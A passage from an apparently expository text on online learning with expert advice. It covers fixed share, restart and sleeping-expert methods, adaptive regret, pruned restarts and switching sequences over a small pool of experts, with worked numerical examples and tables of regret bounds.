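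A run-length prior over N experts generally needs a weight for each pair of expert and segment start, so the total time is of order Nn². But if τ is geometric, the chance of a switch doesn't depend on m and the method is fixed share again. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* adds that negative binomial distributions and those with a maximum length also have fast versions. Under all these distributions, the probability of long segments falls exponentially or reaches zero, so one very long segment can add a great deal to the regret.

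### Experts that learn

An expert may itself learn from the data, and then it matters which data it has seen. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, compare three ways of training the expert that a switching sequence names for a segment:

- The expert learns from all the data since round 1, including other segments. Ordinary fixed share competes with this benchmark.
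- A fresh copy learns only from the segment and treats it as the whole data set.
- A fresh copy learns only from the segment but knows the round number, and treats the earlier rounds as unobserved.

Their test case is an expert that tracks a rising mean, which it assumes starts at 0 and in each round rises by 1 with probability θ or stays the same. They generated ten segments of 100 outcomes, with values rising by 0.1 or 0.3 per round, and used two experts with θ set to these two rates. In one data set, every segment starts again from 0. When the values drop back to near 0, an expert that has followed them up to 30 loses several hundred nats in that round alone, because its model doesn't allow the mean to fall. The fresh copy that treats the segment as the whole data set does best by far.

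In the other data set, each segment continues as if its rise had begun in round 1, so a segment with rate 0.3 that starts in round 501 has a first value near 150. A copy that assumes the mean has just started at 0 loses about 11,000 nats on that value. A copy that uses the round number predicts about 150 and does best by far on this data set.

To compete with fresh copies of the experts, a forecaster needs to know what each expert would have predicted after a restart in any earlier round, so one prediction per expert per round is not enough. Running a copy of each expert from every possible starting round supplies these predictions. Koolen and van Erven warn that the quadratic running time effectively stops the algorithm after, say, 100,000 outcomes.

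The copies are unnecessary for experts that are hidden Markov models, like the one that tracks a rising mean. Such an expert's next prediction depends only on its current hidden state. Copies in the same state therefore predict alike from then on, whenever they started, so the forecaster can merge their weights and keep one weight per state. In each round it moves a fraction 1 − α of the weight according to the expert's own transition probabilities and returns the fraction α to the expert's starting state. If the fresh copies are given the round number, the method is as fast as fixed share. If they aren't, its running time is of the same order when the number of hidden states is finite, but in the worst case it can be as slow as running every copy. Both versions have the same regret bound as fixed share. The shortcut doesn't help with a neural network that trains during the game, because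 there is no practical way to list its states.

Fresh copies of the experts do not always predict better. In the *Dorian Gray* experiment, restarting the more complex model at the switch would discard the 100,000 characters it had learned from. When the pattern in the data stays the same, Koolen and van Erven recommend training the experts on all the data, which requires only one weight per expert.

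### Pools too large for one weight each

Some pools have too many experts to store a weight for each one. In the shortest-path problem, an expert is a route through a network, and its loss is the total delay on its roads. A journey with 20 stages and two roads per stage has 2²⁰ routes, or about a million, but only 40 roads. Under exponential weights, a route's weight is a product with one factor for each of its roads. The sum of the weights over all routes is therefore the product of 20 sums of two factors, so the forecaster can work with 40 numbers instead of a million.

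The share step of fixed share breaks this shortcut. It adds the same amount to every route's weight, so the weight becomes a product plus a constant. Each later round multiplies the existing terms and adds another constant, so after t rounds the weight has t terms, one for each round in which weight was shared out. Each term belongs to a copy of exponential weights that started in that round. The restart method keeps these terms separate and stores 40 numbers per copy.

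György and colleagues make this point about dynamic programming, the general name for such shortcuts, and say that the efficient form of fixed share is incompatible with it. Their examples of problems with large pools include lossless data compression and lossy compression with limited delay. For the 20-stage journey over 10,000 rounds, the copies need about two billion updates, while fixed share with a weight per route needs about ten billion. With 50 stages there are 10¹⁵ routes, and only the copies are feasible.

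The rain example is similar. Laplace's rule is exponential weights with equal starting weights on every constant probability between 0 and 1. This pool is infinite, but the rule needs to store only two counts. A forecaster could instead use fixed share on a grid of 1,000 constant probabilities, which takes 1,000 updates per round regardless of the game's length. In games of more than about 2,000 rounds, this needs less total computation than the copies.

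### When the starts merge

When the pool of experts is fixed and small enough to list, there is often no need to store s, the time of the last switch. Fixed share is equivalent to a layer of restarted copies, as noted in the section on its update, and the recursion for vₜ(s) shows why.

Let each copy run exponential weights over the same N experts, under logarithmic loss with η = 1. Write q(i|s) for the share that copy s gives to expert i in round t, and Vₜ(i) = Σₛ vₜ(s) q(i|s) for the total weight on expert i over all copies. After the outcome, the top layer multiplies the weight of copy s by the probability that this copy gave to the outcome, Σⱼ q(j|s) e^(−ℓⱼ). Copy s multiplies the share of expert i by e^(−ℓᵢ) and divides it by the same sum. The sums cancel, so the weight of each copy-expert pair, vₜ(s) q(i|s), is multiplied by e^(−ℓᵢ).

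If the switch probability is the same for every s, call it αₜ₊₁. Adding up over the copies then gives

Vₜ₊₁(i) = (1 − αₜ₊₁) e^(−ℓᵢ) Vₜ(i) + (αₜ₊₁/N) Σⱼ e^(−ℓⱼ) Vₜ(j)

which is fixed share with rate αₜ₊₁. The merging fails for run-length priors and for learning experts that restart, because the switch probability or the expert's loss then depends on s. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, merging reduces about 5 million weight updates to 10,000. For other exp-concave losses, the copies and fixed share can differ slightly in their forecasts but have the same regret bound.

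*Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, by Hazan and Seshadhri, introduces a restart method called Follow the Leading History. In its most accurate version, the copy of the base forecaster that starts in round t gets a fraction 1/t of all weight. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that this version makes the same predictions as fixed share with switching rate 1/t when the base forecaster is exponential weights over N experts.

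### Sleeping experts

The same algorithm can also be derived without restarts. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues study experts that may abstain. An expert is awake in the rounds when it predicts and asleep when it abstains. For example, a text classifier can have one expert for each of 100,000 words, awake only when its word appears in the article.

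The forecaster predicts with a weighted average of the awake experts' predictions. After the outcome, it multiplies each awake expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the forecaster gave to it. It leaves the weights of sleeping experts unchanged. This is equivalent to ordinary exponential weights in which every sleeping expert copies the forecaster's prediction. An expert then has the same loss as the forecaster while it sleeps, so those rounds add nothing to the regret. Over the rounds in which the expert is awake, the forecaster therefore loses at most ln(1/π) more than the expert, where π is the expert's starting weight.

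Freund and colleagues handle switching by creating a virtual expert for each real expert and each stretch of rounds. The virtual expert repeats the real expert's predictions during that stretch and sleeps in all other rounds. A switching sequence with k + 1 segments then corresponds to k + 1 virtual experts, exactly one of which is awake in each round. Although there are infinitely many stretches, the forecaster stores only N weights, one for each real expert, because it needs only the total weight of the awake virtual experts that follow that expert. It doesn't require n or k in advance. Their regret bound exceeds the one from counting sequences by about ln n per segment, or roughly 41 nats in total in the running example.

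The method does better than that bound suggests. The starting weights depend on when a stretch ends but not on when it begins. In round t, the virtual experts still awake therefore have the same total starting weight for every real expert and every past start. This common factor cancels from the average, and with it any effect of the end dates. Adamskiy and colleagues accordingly use a simpler pool, in which a virtual expert wakes up once and never sleeps again. With b(t) as the starting weight of each virtual expert that wakes in round t, they prove that the method equals fixed share with rate

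αₜ = b(t)/(b(1) + b(2) + … + b(t))

Equal weights give αₜ = 1/t, the restart rate Hazan and Seshadhri use. For any stretch that ends in round q, the forecaster then competes with at most Nq virtual experts of equal weight, so the bound is ln N + ln q. With ten experts and six segments in 1,000 rounds, these bounds add up to at most about 55 nats.

The restart and sleeping-experts methods use the same table, with a row for each start and a column for each expert. The restart method combines the experts within each row and then combines the rows. The sleeping-experts method adds up each column. The forecast needs only the column totals, so fixed share stores only those.

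### Regret on every stretch

Adaptive regret is the forecaster's largest regret against the best single expert over any run of consecutive rounds. Adamskiy and colleagues trace the idea to Littlestone and Warmuth's 1994 paper, and Hazan and Seshadhri gave it the current name.

For fixed share, the exact worst case given earlier for a constant rate extends to rates that change over time. Take a stretch from round r to round q. If αₜ is the fraction of weight shared out just before round t, and α₁ = 1, the worst case under logarithmic loss is

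ln(N/αᵣ) + Σ ln(1/(1 − αₜ + αₜ/N)), with the sum over t = r + 1, …, q

A falling rate increases the first term for late stretches, because the minimum weight is smaller, and reduces the sum, because the forecaster shares out less weight. The table compares a constant rate with three falling rates that Adamskiy and colleagues analyse. The values are in nats, for ten experts.

| Switching rate | Rounds 501 to 600 | Rounds 501 to 1,000,000 | Rounds 1 to 1,000,000 |
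|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8.0 | 4,515 | 4,512 |
| about 1/t | 8.7 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| about 1/(t ln t) | 12.4 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| about 1/t² | 15.7 | 15.7 | 3.3 |

Ordinary exponential weights has a regret bound of 2.3 nats over the whole game. A sharing rate of 1/t² adds at most one nat to that and gives a guarantee for every stretch of the game. But a switch late in the game can add a lot of regret, because the new expert's weight may be as low as 1/(Nt²).

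Adamskiy and colleagues' proof that fixed share is optimal for adaptive regret starts with the regret in a single round. Suppose a forecaster with ten experts guarantees a regret of at most 7.6 nats in any one round. It must then keep a weight of at least e^(−7.6), about 1/2,000, on every expert, because any expert could be the only one that is right. The weights on the other nine experts therefore add up to at least 0.0045, so even the best expert never has a weight above 0.9955. When one expert stays right and all the others are wrong, the forecaster loses at least 0.0045 nats per round. Fixed share with α = 0.005 has exactly these minimum weights and loses exactly this much.

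The same argument rules out some bounds that depend only on the round r in which a stretch begins. Adamskiy and colleagues show that a bound of the form a(r) plus a constant is possible exactly when the sum of e^(−a(r)) over all rounds is finite. So a(r) can be 2 ln r but not ln r. Giving up all guarantees for stretches that begin early improves the later ones by at most a constant.

These optimality results hold for logarithmic loss. Adamskiy and colleagues leave the matching lower bounds for square loss and similar losses open.

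A forecaster can have optimal adaptive regret without having optimal switching regret. An adaptive regret of R implies a switching regret of at most (k + 1)R, but good switching regret doesn't imply good adaptive regret, because a gain on one stretch can offset a poor result on another. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* points out that adaptive regret can't express the benefit of modelling how switches are distributed. In the example with a burst of 40 switches, the run-length prior's bound is 32 nats below that of the best constant-rate fixed share, and this advantage comes from the pattern of all the segments together.

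For losses that are only convex, a single regret bound for all stretches is weak. Over a million rounds, a bound of order √n is about 1,000, but regret on a stretch of 500 rounds with losses between 0 and 1 can't exceed 500 anyway. *Dual Adaptivity* (2025) therefore calls the original notion weakly adaptive regret. The strongly adaptive version, which Daniely and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes the bound depend on the length m of the stretch. The best rate *Dual Adaptivity* reports for it is of order √(m ln n). For a stretch of 100 rounds in a game of a million, that is about 37, up to a constant.

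Merging starts doesn't help when the experts are all the points of a continuous region, such as the possible weights of a linear model with d inputs. For exp-concave losses, Hazan and Seshadhri's restarts keep the regret on every stretch to order d ln n, but they need t copies in round t, as *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) notes. Hazan and Seshadhri also give a faster version with fewer copies, whose adaptive regret is of order (ln n)² for a fixed d.

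## Cutting the quadratic cost by dropping restarts

The restart method starts a copy of the base forecaster in every round and never stops one, so its computation grows with the square of n. Most of these copies add little. In round 1,000, for example, the copies that began in rounds 500 and 501 have seen almost the same data, so their predictions are almost the same. György and colleagues therefore stop most copies early, on a fixed schedule with one adjustable number, g, where a larger g keeps more copies running and reduces regret.

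### How long each copy runs

Each starting round s can be written in exactly one way as s = o · 2^u, where o is odd. Under the pruning rule, the copy that starts in round s runs for g · 2^u rounds. With g = 1, the copy from round 13 runs for one round because 13 is odd, and the copy from round 12 = 3 · 4 runs for four.

| Starting round (g = 1) | 2^u | Rounds in which the copy runs | Running in round 13? |
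|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 to 15 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | no |
| 10 | 2 | 10 to 11 | no |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | no |
| 12 | 4 | 12 to 15 | yes |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | yes |

The copies started in rounds 1 to 7 have all stopped by round 8, and only three copies are running in round 13. The binary form of 13 is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1, and the three copies started in rounds 8, 12 (8 + 4) and 13 (8 + 4 + 1). With g = 1, the number of copies running in round t always equals the number of ones in the binary form of t, which is seven for round 1,000,000.

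For larger g, consider the copies that share the same exponent u. They start at odd multiples of 2^u, so a new one appears every 2 · 2^u rounds, and each runs for g · 2^u rounds. At most ⌈g/2⌉ of them can therefore overlap. The exponent takes at most ⌊log₂ t⌋ + 1 different values up to round t, so at most

⌈g/2⌉ · (⌊log₂ t⌋ + 1)

copies are running in round t. With g = 4 and t = 13 this cap is eight. The actual number is seven, with copies from rounds 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 12 and 13.

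The recursion for the weights vₜ(s) needs only one change. In the first round after copy s stops, its switch probability p(t|s) becomes 1, so all its weight moves to the copy that starts in that round.

With g = 1, a game of 10,000 rounds takes 64,613 steps of the base forecaster instead of about 50 million. At one second per step, that is 18 hours instead of 19 months. In the shortest-path example with 20 stages, where each copy stores 40 numbers, the number of updates falls from two billion to 2.6 million.

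A weakness of g = 1 is that only the newly started copy runs in rounds that are powers of two, such as round 512, because these numbers have a single one in binary. Laplace's rule then predicts a 50% chance of rain despite 511 days of data. With g = 3, the copy from round 256 runs until round 1,023, and some running copy has always processed at least half of the past rounds.

### Covering a segment with the remaining copies

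Suppose the best sequence follows one expert from round 65 to round 164. Without pruning, the copy started in round 65 learns throughout this segment. With g = 1, it stops after one round, and the forecaster has to rely on a chain of copies, each taking over from the one before, to compete with that expert.

| g | Copies that cover rounds 65 to 164 | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65, 66–67, 68–71, 72–79, 80–95, 96–127, 128–164 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 37 |
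| 3 | 65–67, 68–79, 80–127, 128–164 | 3, 12, 48, 37 |

The lengths grow geometrically for any starting round. Suppose a copy starts in round o · 2^u, with o odd. The chain can move to a new copy at any of the rounds (o + 1) · 2^u, …, (o + g) · 2^u, the last of which is the first round after the old copy stops. Among the g + 1 consecutive integers o, …, o + g, at least one is divisible by 2^⌊log₂(g+1)⌋, and it can't be o, which is odd. The chain moves to the copy that starts in the round equal to that integer times 2^u. The exponent of 2 in this round is at least u + ⌊log₂(g+1)⌋, so the new copy can run at least 2^⌊log₂(g+1)⌋ times as long as the old one.

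A segment of m rounds therefore needs at most

⌈log₂ m / ⌊log₂(g+1)⌋⌉ + 1

copies. For 100 rounds this gives eight copies with g = 1 and five with g = 3, one more in each case than the example needs. Since ⌊log₂(g+1)⌋ increases only at g = 3, 7, 15 and so on, a value in between, such as g = 4, keeps more copies running without improving this bound.

### The regret with pruning

Each copy in a chain now adds what a whole segment added without pruning: (ln N)/η for learning the best expert, if the base forecaster is exponential weights, and at most about (ln n)/η for the change of copy. For an exp-concave loss and at least one switch, György and colleagues prove that, apart from smaller terms,

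regret ≤ ((k + 1)/η) · F · (ln N + ln n), with F = log₂(n/(k+1)) / ⌊log₂(g+1)⌋ + 2

Without pruning, the same bound holds with F = 1. It comes from a prior whose switching rate falls roughly as ε/t, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1, so the forecaster does not need n or k as inputs. The table gives F for a million rounds and five switches. Its last column gives the full bound, including the smaller terms, under logarithmic loss with ten experts and ε = 1/2.

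| g | Most copies running at once | Factor F | Regret bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19.3 | 1,944 |
| 3 | 40 | 10.7 | 1,069 |
| 63 | 640 | 4.9 | 486 |
| 2,047 | 20,480 | 3.6 | 354 |
| no pruning | 1,000,000 | 1 | 94 |

Going from 20 copies to 640 reduces the bound by a factor of four, but going from 640 to 20,480 reduces it by just over a quarter. Even for g = 1, the bound is only 0.002 nats per round. The ten fixed experts are only an illustration, because fixed share handles them with ten weights and no pruning loss.

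The bound for g = 1 is also loose. György and colleagues tighten it for the run-length prior that sets the switch probability to ½/(m + 1) after m rounds. They use the geometric growth of the chain to replace most of the ln n with about a quarter of ln(n/(k+1)). In the example, this reduces the bound from 1,944 nats to 734.

The pruning rule allows a further reduction. With g = 1, the chain always changes copies exactly when the old copy stops. The prior gives these changes probability 1, so they add nothing. Only the five real switches and the rounds between them count, and they add 80 nats under the falling rate. Learning the best expert in each copy of the chains adds at most 267 nats, for a total of at most 347.

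For the same reason, the bound in the rain example is moderate with g = 1. Over 1,000 days with five evenly spaced jumps, the switch times still add at most 31.5 nats. Laplace's rule now restarts up to eight times in each segment and adds at most about 20 nats per segment instead of 5. The bound rises from 62 nats to about 150, and the number of steps falls from 500,500 to 4,938.

These figures rely on a worst-case bound for the base forecaster, which may do much better on real data. György and colleagues point out that the tracking method keeps this advantage, because its loss exceeds that of the base forecaster, restarted at the chain's starting rounds, by at most the prior's contribution. This holds even for a base forecaster with no regret bound, such as a neural network.

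### Letting g grow with the game

For constant g, the factor F grows like the logarithm of n, so the regret is of order (k + 1)(ln n)² instead of the optimal (k + 1) ln n. György and colleagues remove the extra logarithm by setting

g = 2n^γ − 1, with γ between 0 and 1

Then log₂(g + 1) = 1 + γ log₂ n, and rounding down reduces it by less than 1. The denominator in F is therefore at least γ log₂ n, which gives F ≤ 1/γ + 2. This no longer depends on n, so the regret is of the optimal order. About n^γ · log₂ n copies run in each round, and the total time is of order n^(1+γ) ln n if a step of the base forecaster takes constant time. For n = 2²⁰, about a million, three choices of γ give whole numbers:

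| γ | g | Most copies running at once | Upper bound on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 84 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 63 | 672 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2,047 | 21,504 | 4 |

Any positive γ gives regret of the optimal order, but a small γ gives a large constant. The bound also overstates the regret when γ is large. At γ = 1 nothing is pruned and the true factor is 1, but the formula gives 3. The grid of √n switching rates takes about the same total time, of order n^1.5, and György and colleagues acknowledge that its bound is better than theirs at γ = 1/2 by a constant factor. But the grid runs copies of fixed share, so it needs a weight for every expert.

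Some earlier methods are special cases of this rule. Willems and Krom used g = 1 under logarithmic loss to compress data whose statistics change abruptly. The faster version of Hazan and Seshadhri's restart method corresponds to g = 4, and György and colleagues had themselves published a version with g = 3. Setting g = n runs every copy to the end, which gives the full quadratic method. Assos and colleagues restate the guarantee of Hazan and Seshadhri's pruned method for any base forecaster. If the base forecaster's regret over n rounds is at most R, the pruned method's regret on every stretch is of order R ln n + (ln n)²/η, and it uses about ln n copies. The factor of ln n on R comes from the length of the chain.

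When total computing time is limited, a small g can also reduce regret. In one of György and colleagues' examples, a coder must round each sample of a signal to one of M levels without waiting for later samples. An expert is a choice of the M levels, and a finer grid of possible levels gives better experts but takes more time. If total time can grow only linearly in n, the best earlier tracking scheme had an excess error per sample of order (k + 1) ln n / n^(1/6). With constant g, the order is √(k + 1) · (ln n)^(3/4) / n^(1/4). For five switches and 10¹² samples, these expressions are 1.7 and 0.03. With g = 2n^γ − 1, the exponent of n in the denominator falls from 1/4 to 1/(4 + 2γ), because running more copies leaves time for fewer candidate levels.

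György and colleagues left open whether a linear-time method can reach the optimal order for large pools when k is unknown. *Near-Linear Time Algorithm with Near-Logarithmic Regret Per Switch for Mixable/Exp-Concave Losses* (2021) has a similar goal.

### Convex losses and regret on every stretch

The chain adds a logarithmic factor to the base forecaster's regret only when that regret grows slowly. Suppose that, with g = 1, copies of length 1, 2, 4 and so on cover a stretch of 100,000 rounds. If the base forecaster's regret over m rounds is ln(m + 1), the copies' regrets add up to about 95 nats, 8.3 times the regret of a single copy that runs throughout. If the base forecaster's regret is √m, as is typical for losses that are only convex, the total is about 800, or 2.5 times the regret of a single copy. The square roots grow geometrically, so the last few make up most of the sum and the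 ratio stays below a constant however long the stretch is.

For convex losses, the extra logarithm comes instead from the top layer, which has to find the right copy among many. A single learning rate doesn't suit both short-lived and long-lived copies, so Daniely and colleagues' 2015 method varies the rate with each copy's lifetime.

*On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Lu and Hazan, 2022) uses a rule of this kind and gives a short proof. Let a copy have lifetime L and learning rate √((ln n)/L), capped at 1/2, and let losses in a round differ by at most 1.

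1. After each round, the forecaster multiplies the copy's weight by 1 + (learning rate) × (forecaster's loss − copy's loss).
2. Now divide each weight by its copy's learning rate. Because the loss is convex, the sum of these rescaled weights never rises through the updates. It grows only when a new copy enters, with a rescaled weight of 1.
3. After t rounds the sum is therefore at most t, and so is each copy's rescaled weight.
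4. A copy that does much better than the forecaster would exceed this limit. Taking logarithms gives a regret against the copy of at most about (ln n)/(learning rate) + (learning rate) × L, which is of order √(L ln n).

Daniely and colleagues' method runs about ln n copies in each round and has regret of order √m · ln n on every stretch of m rounds. In 2017, Jun and colleagues reduced the regret to order √(m ln n) with the same number of copies by replacing the top layer with one based on betting. For a stretch of 10,000 rounds in a game of a million, the two expressions are about 1,380 and 370, ignoring constant factors. Neither method requires the number of switches or the segment lengths as input.

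For strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least some constant λ everywhere, *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) gives an explicit bound. If the slope of the loss is at most G and c copies cover a stretch, the regret there is at most

(G²/2λ) · (c + (3c + 4) ln n)

For square loss with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, λ = 2 and G = 2, so the first factor is 1. With a million rounds in total, a stretch of 100,000 rounds can take about 18 copies to cover. The bound for 18 copies is about 820, which is less than 0.01 per round of the stretch. A stretch that needs only a few copies can be too short for the bound to be useful. For example, the 100 rounds from 65 to 164 take seven copies with g = 1, and the bound is about 350, but the regret can't exceed 100.

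### Lifetimes that grow even faster

Lu and Hazan's basic method reduces the number of copies from order ln n to order ln ln n by roughly squaring the lifetime from one level to the next instead of doubling it. In a game of a million rounds, the lifetimes are 4, 8, 32, 512 and 131,072, with at most four copies of each running at once. The regret on a stretch of m rounds is of order m^(3/4) √(ln n).

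The exponent 3/4 comes from how the copies cover a stretch of m rounds. Because the gaps between lifetimes are so large, Lu and Hazan can guarantee only that some copy covers the last √m rounds, up to a factor of two. Applying this repeatedly to the earlier rounds gives a chain of order √m copies. Each has regret of order m^(1/4), the square root of its length, so the total regret is of order m^(3/4). If lifetimes grow more slowly, with exponents multiplied by 1 + ε instead of 2 at each level, the regret is of order m^((1+ε)/2) √(ln n) with (ln ln n)/ε copies. For exp-concave losses, the regret is of order m^ε (ln n)/ε.

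The refined method reduces the number of copies only asymptotically, with no saving at realistic lengths. In a game of a million rounds, the basic method can have up to 20 copies running, which is the cap for g = 1. Lu and Hazan's cap for the refined method is 4 · log(log₂ n), where the outer logarithm has base 1 + ε. For ε = 0.1, this cap is about 126 copies in the same game, and it falls below log₂ n + 1 only in games of more than about 10⁶⁸ rounds.

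The proven constants are also large. The basic bound is 36 m^(3/4) √(ln n) when losses in a round differ by at most 1. Since the regret can't exceed m, this bound is informative only in games of more than about 700 million rounds. The method could do much better in practice than its bound, but the theorem is no reason to prefer it for games of ordinary length.

Lu and Hazan also prove a limit on their technique. If a copy covers only about the last m^(1/q) rounds of each stretch, every regret bound that the recursion yields is at least of order m^(1 − 1/(2q)), which for q = 2 is the m^(3/4) above. Lifetimes that grow still faster would reduce the number of copies to order ln ln ln n, but they push the exponent towards 1, where the bound is trivial. The result applies only to proofs that build up a stretch from its end and doesn't rule out other methods.

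### Removing the logarithm for convex losses

Pasteris, Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Online Convex Optimisation*, remove the logarithm from the regret for convex losses. Their method, RESET, has a total regret of order √m₁ + √m₂ + … simultaneously for every way of dividing the rounds into segments of lengths m₁, m₂, …. They also prove a matching lower bound for each division, so even a forecaster who knew the switch times in advance could not improve the order.

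RESET takes n to be a power of two and has log₂ n + 1 levels. Level i runs one copy of the base forecaster and restarts it every 2^i rounds. In round 13 of a game with 16 rounds, the copies on levels 0 to 4 began in rounds 13, 13, 13, 9 and 1. The forecaster combines them from the bottom up:

1. Start with the prediction of the copy on level 0.
2. On each higher level, average the result so far with that level's own copy, using a mixing weight that belongs to the level.
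3. The average on the top level is the forecast.

After each round, every level updates its mixing weight with exponential weights, treating its own copy and the combined prediction from the levels below as two experts. Level i uses learning rate √(2 ln 2 / 2^i) and resets its weight to 1/2 when it restarts.

The logarithm disappears because each level chooses between only two options. The top layers described above choose among all the copies at once, which adds a term of order ln n inside the square root. Here the choice on level i adds only a constant times √(2^i) to the regret over a block of 2^i rounds. This regret adds up over many levels, but the sums form geometric series. Suppose there are k evenly spaced switches. On a level with blocks much shorter than n/k, about k blocks contain a switch, and together they add k√(2^i), which grows with the level. On a level with much longer blocks,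 all n/2^i blocks together add n/√(2^i), which shrinks with the level. Both series are largest where the blocks are about n/k rounds long, so the total is of order √(kn).

The base forecaster must have a regret of at most c₀√m over m rounds when m is given in advance. The theorem also requires a bounded convex region of choices, loss functions with bounded slopes, and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The loss functions do not need curvature. The regret is then at most (3.41c₀ + 13.7) times the sum of the square roots. Exponential weights over ten experts has c₀ = √((ln 10)/2) ≈ 1.07, so the multiplier is about 17.4.

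For 2²⁰ rounds and five evenly spaced switches, RESET's bound is about 43,600. Fixed share with the right α and η has a bound of about 6,480, despite its logarithm. With these constants, RESET's bound becomes lower only after more than 10³⁰⁰ rounds. The comparison somewhat favors fixed share, which needs to know k and n, while RESET adapts to unequal segments without any tuning. But with ten experts, removing the logarithm improves the guarantee only in games too long to play.

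RESET also guarantees less than Daniely and colleagues' method in one respect, since it bounds the total regret over all segments but not the regret on any single stretch.

### The logarithms that remain for curved losses

The target is lower for curved losses, because the base forecaster's regret grows only like ln m. The standard case is a linear model with d inputs. If its losses are exp-concave, Online Newton Step, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the losses' curvature, has regret of order d ln m. If they are strongly convex, plain gradient descent has regret of order ln m. Assos and colleagues show that combining these algorithms with Hazan and Seshadhri's pruned restarts gives a regret per segment of order d (ln n)² for Online Newton Step and (ln n)² for gradient descent.

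Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic Switching Regret for Online Convex Optimization*, extend RESET's tree of intervals to these losses. Their method, IRESET, replaces the top layer with one that has a second-order regret bound, which depends on the squared differences between the copies' losses and the forecaster's. For curved losses, the forecaster gains from averaging predictions that disagree, and this gain can offset the squared differences. According to *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*, the total regret is of order d · Σ (ln m)² for exp-concave losses and Σ (ln m)² for strongly convex ones, where the sum is over segments and m is the length of each.

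IRESET therefore replaces ln n, where n is the length of the whole game, with ln m, where m is the length of a segment, but the logarithm is still squared. With a million rounds and segments of 100 rounds, (ln m)² is a ninth of (ln n)². With six equal segments, it is about three quarters of (ln n)², and constant factors could easily hide that gain. For strongly convex losses, Assos and colleagues give a lower bound of order k, so the upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

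| Method | Losses | Order of the regret for a segment of m rounds | Bound on every stretch? | Order of the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned restarts, constant g | exp-concave, d inputs | d (ln n)² | yes | ln n |
| Pruned restarts, g = 2n^γ − 1 | exp-concave, N experts | (1/γ + 2)(ln N + ln n) | yes | n^γ ln n |
| Daniely and colleagues | convex | √m · ln n | yes | ln n |
| Jun and colleagues | convex | √(m ln n) | yes | ln n |
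| Lu and Hazan, refined | convex | m^((1+ε)/2) √(ln n) | yes | (ln ln n)/ε |
| RESET | convex | √m | no, only the sum | ln n |
| IRESET | exp-concave, d inputs | d (ln m)² | no, only the sum | ln n, if one copy runs per level |

A guarantee such as IRESET's also extends to a drifting benchmark through the random sequences in *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*. For strongly convex losses and a path of length 1 over a million rounds, a random sequence that stays within a typical distance δ of the path switches about 1/δ times. Errors in opposite directions cancel, leaving only a term of order δ² per round. With δ = 0.01, there are about 100 switches and the approximation adds about 100 to the regret, up to constants and logarithms. A sequence that is not random adds an error of order δ per round, so the best choice is δ = 0.001, which gives about 1,000 switches and adds about 1,000 to the regret.

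In all these methods, each new segment starts a new chain of copies and adds the base forecaster's regret to the bound again. This happens even if the benchmark returns to an expert it followed earlier, because the copies that had given that expert a high weight have stopped or lost their own weight.

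## Sequences that return to the same few experts

The best expert may change many times but always be one of a few. For example, one weather model may do best in the monsoon and another in the dry season, so the best sequence alternates between them for years. Restart methods do not benefit when an earlier expert becomes best again. In 2000, Yoav Freund posed the open problem of whether a forecaster can do better when the best sequence switches often but uses only a few experts from a large pool.

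### Counting sequences with a small pool

Freund's benchmark is the best switching sequence with k switches and only p distinct experts, where p is much smaller than both k and N. To specify such a sequence, choose the p experts, the switch times, the first expert, and one of the other p − 1 experts at each switch. This gives

C(N, p) · C(n − 1, k) · p · (p − 1)ᵏ

sequences. The example in this section has 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds, 50 switches and three distinct experts. The table gives the logarithm of the count in nats, next to the count without a limit on the experts.

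| Part of the count | Any experts | Three distinct experts |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the experts | 352 | 55 |
| Placing the switches | 312 | 312 |
| Total | 664 | 367 |

Limiting the sequence to three experts doesn't change how many nats it takes to specify the switch times. Without the limit, each switch has 999 possible destinations, which adds 6.9 nats. With it, each switch has two, which adds 0.7 nats, and choosing the three experts adds 19 nats once. With a million experts instead of a thousand, the total rises to 1,016 nats without the limit but only to 387 with it.

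Under logarithmic loss with at least as many outcomes as experts, no forecaster can guarantee a regret below 367 nats in the example, by the same argument as for unrestricted sequences. Freund suggested running fixed share separately on every possible pool of p experts and combining the results by exponential weights. This method has a regret bound of about 370 nats in the example, but there are 166 million pools of three experts, so it needs about 500 million weights. For pools of ten, it would need 2.6 × 10²⁴ weights.

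Bousquet and Warmuth prove that finding the best such sequence is NP-complete, even when all the outcomes are known. They reduce from three-dimensional matching, where the question is whether, given three sets of m elements and a list of allowed triples, m of the triples cover every element exactly once. The reduction has one round for each element and one expert for each triple, and each expert predicts correctly only in the rounds for its triple's three elements. A sequence with m distinct experts and no loss then exists exactly when a matching does. The result applies to choosing a sequence in hindsight, and Bousquet and Warmuth could not turn it into a lower bound on a forecaster's regret.

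### Why fixed share gains nothing from returns

When the best sequence leaves an expert, that expert's weight under fixed share falls towards the floor of α/N, the same level as experts that have never predicted well. With α = 0.005 and 1,000 experts, the floor is five millionths. Returning to the expert can therefore add as much regret as switching to a new one, up to ln(N/α) ≈ 12.2 nats. In the example, the fixed-share bound is 667 nats whether the sequence uses three experts or 51.

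### Mixing in past weights

Bousquet and Warmuth's solution is to share weight according to past weights instead of equally. Write uₜ for the list of all N weights just after the loss step of round t, and u₀ for the equal weights at the start. The loss step is the usual one. The share step becomes

new v = ρ(0) u₀ + ρ(1) u₁ + … + ρ(t) uₜ

where the coefficients ρ(s) are at least zero and add up to 1. The latest weights get ρ(t) = 1 − α, and the forecaster divides the remaining α among the earlier ones. Fixed share gives all of it to u₀. Bousquet and Warmuth propose two other schemes:

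- *Uniform past* gives each of the t earlier lists the same coefficient, α/t.
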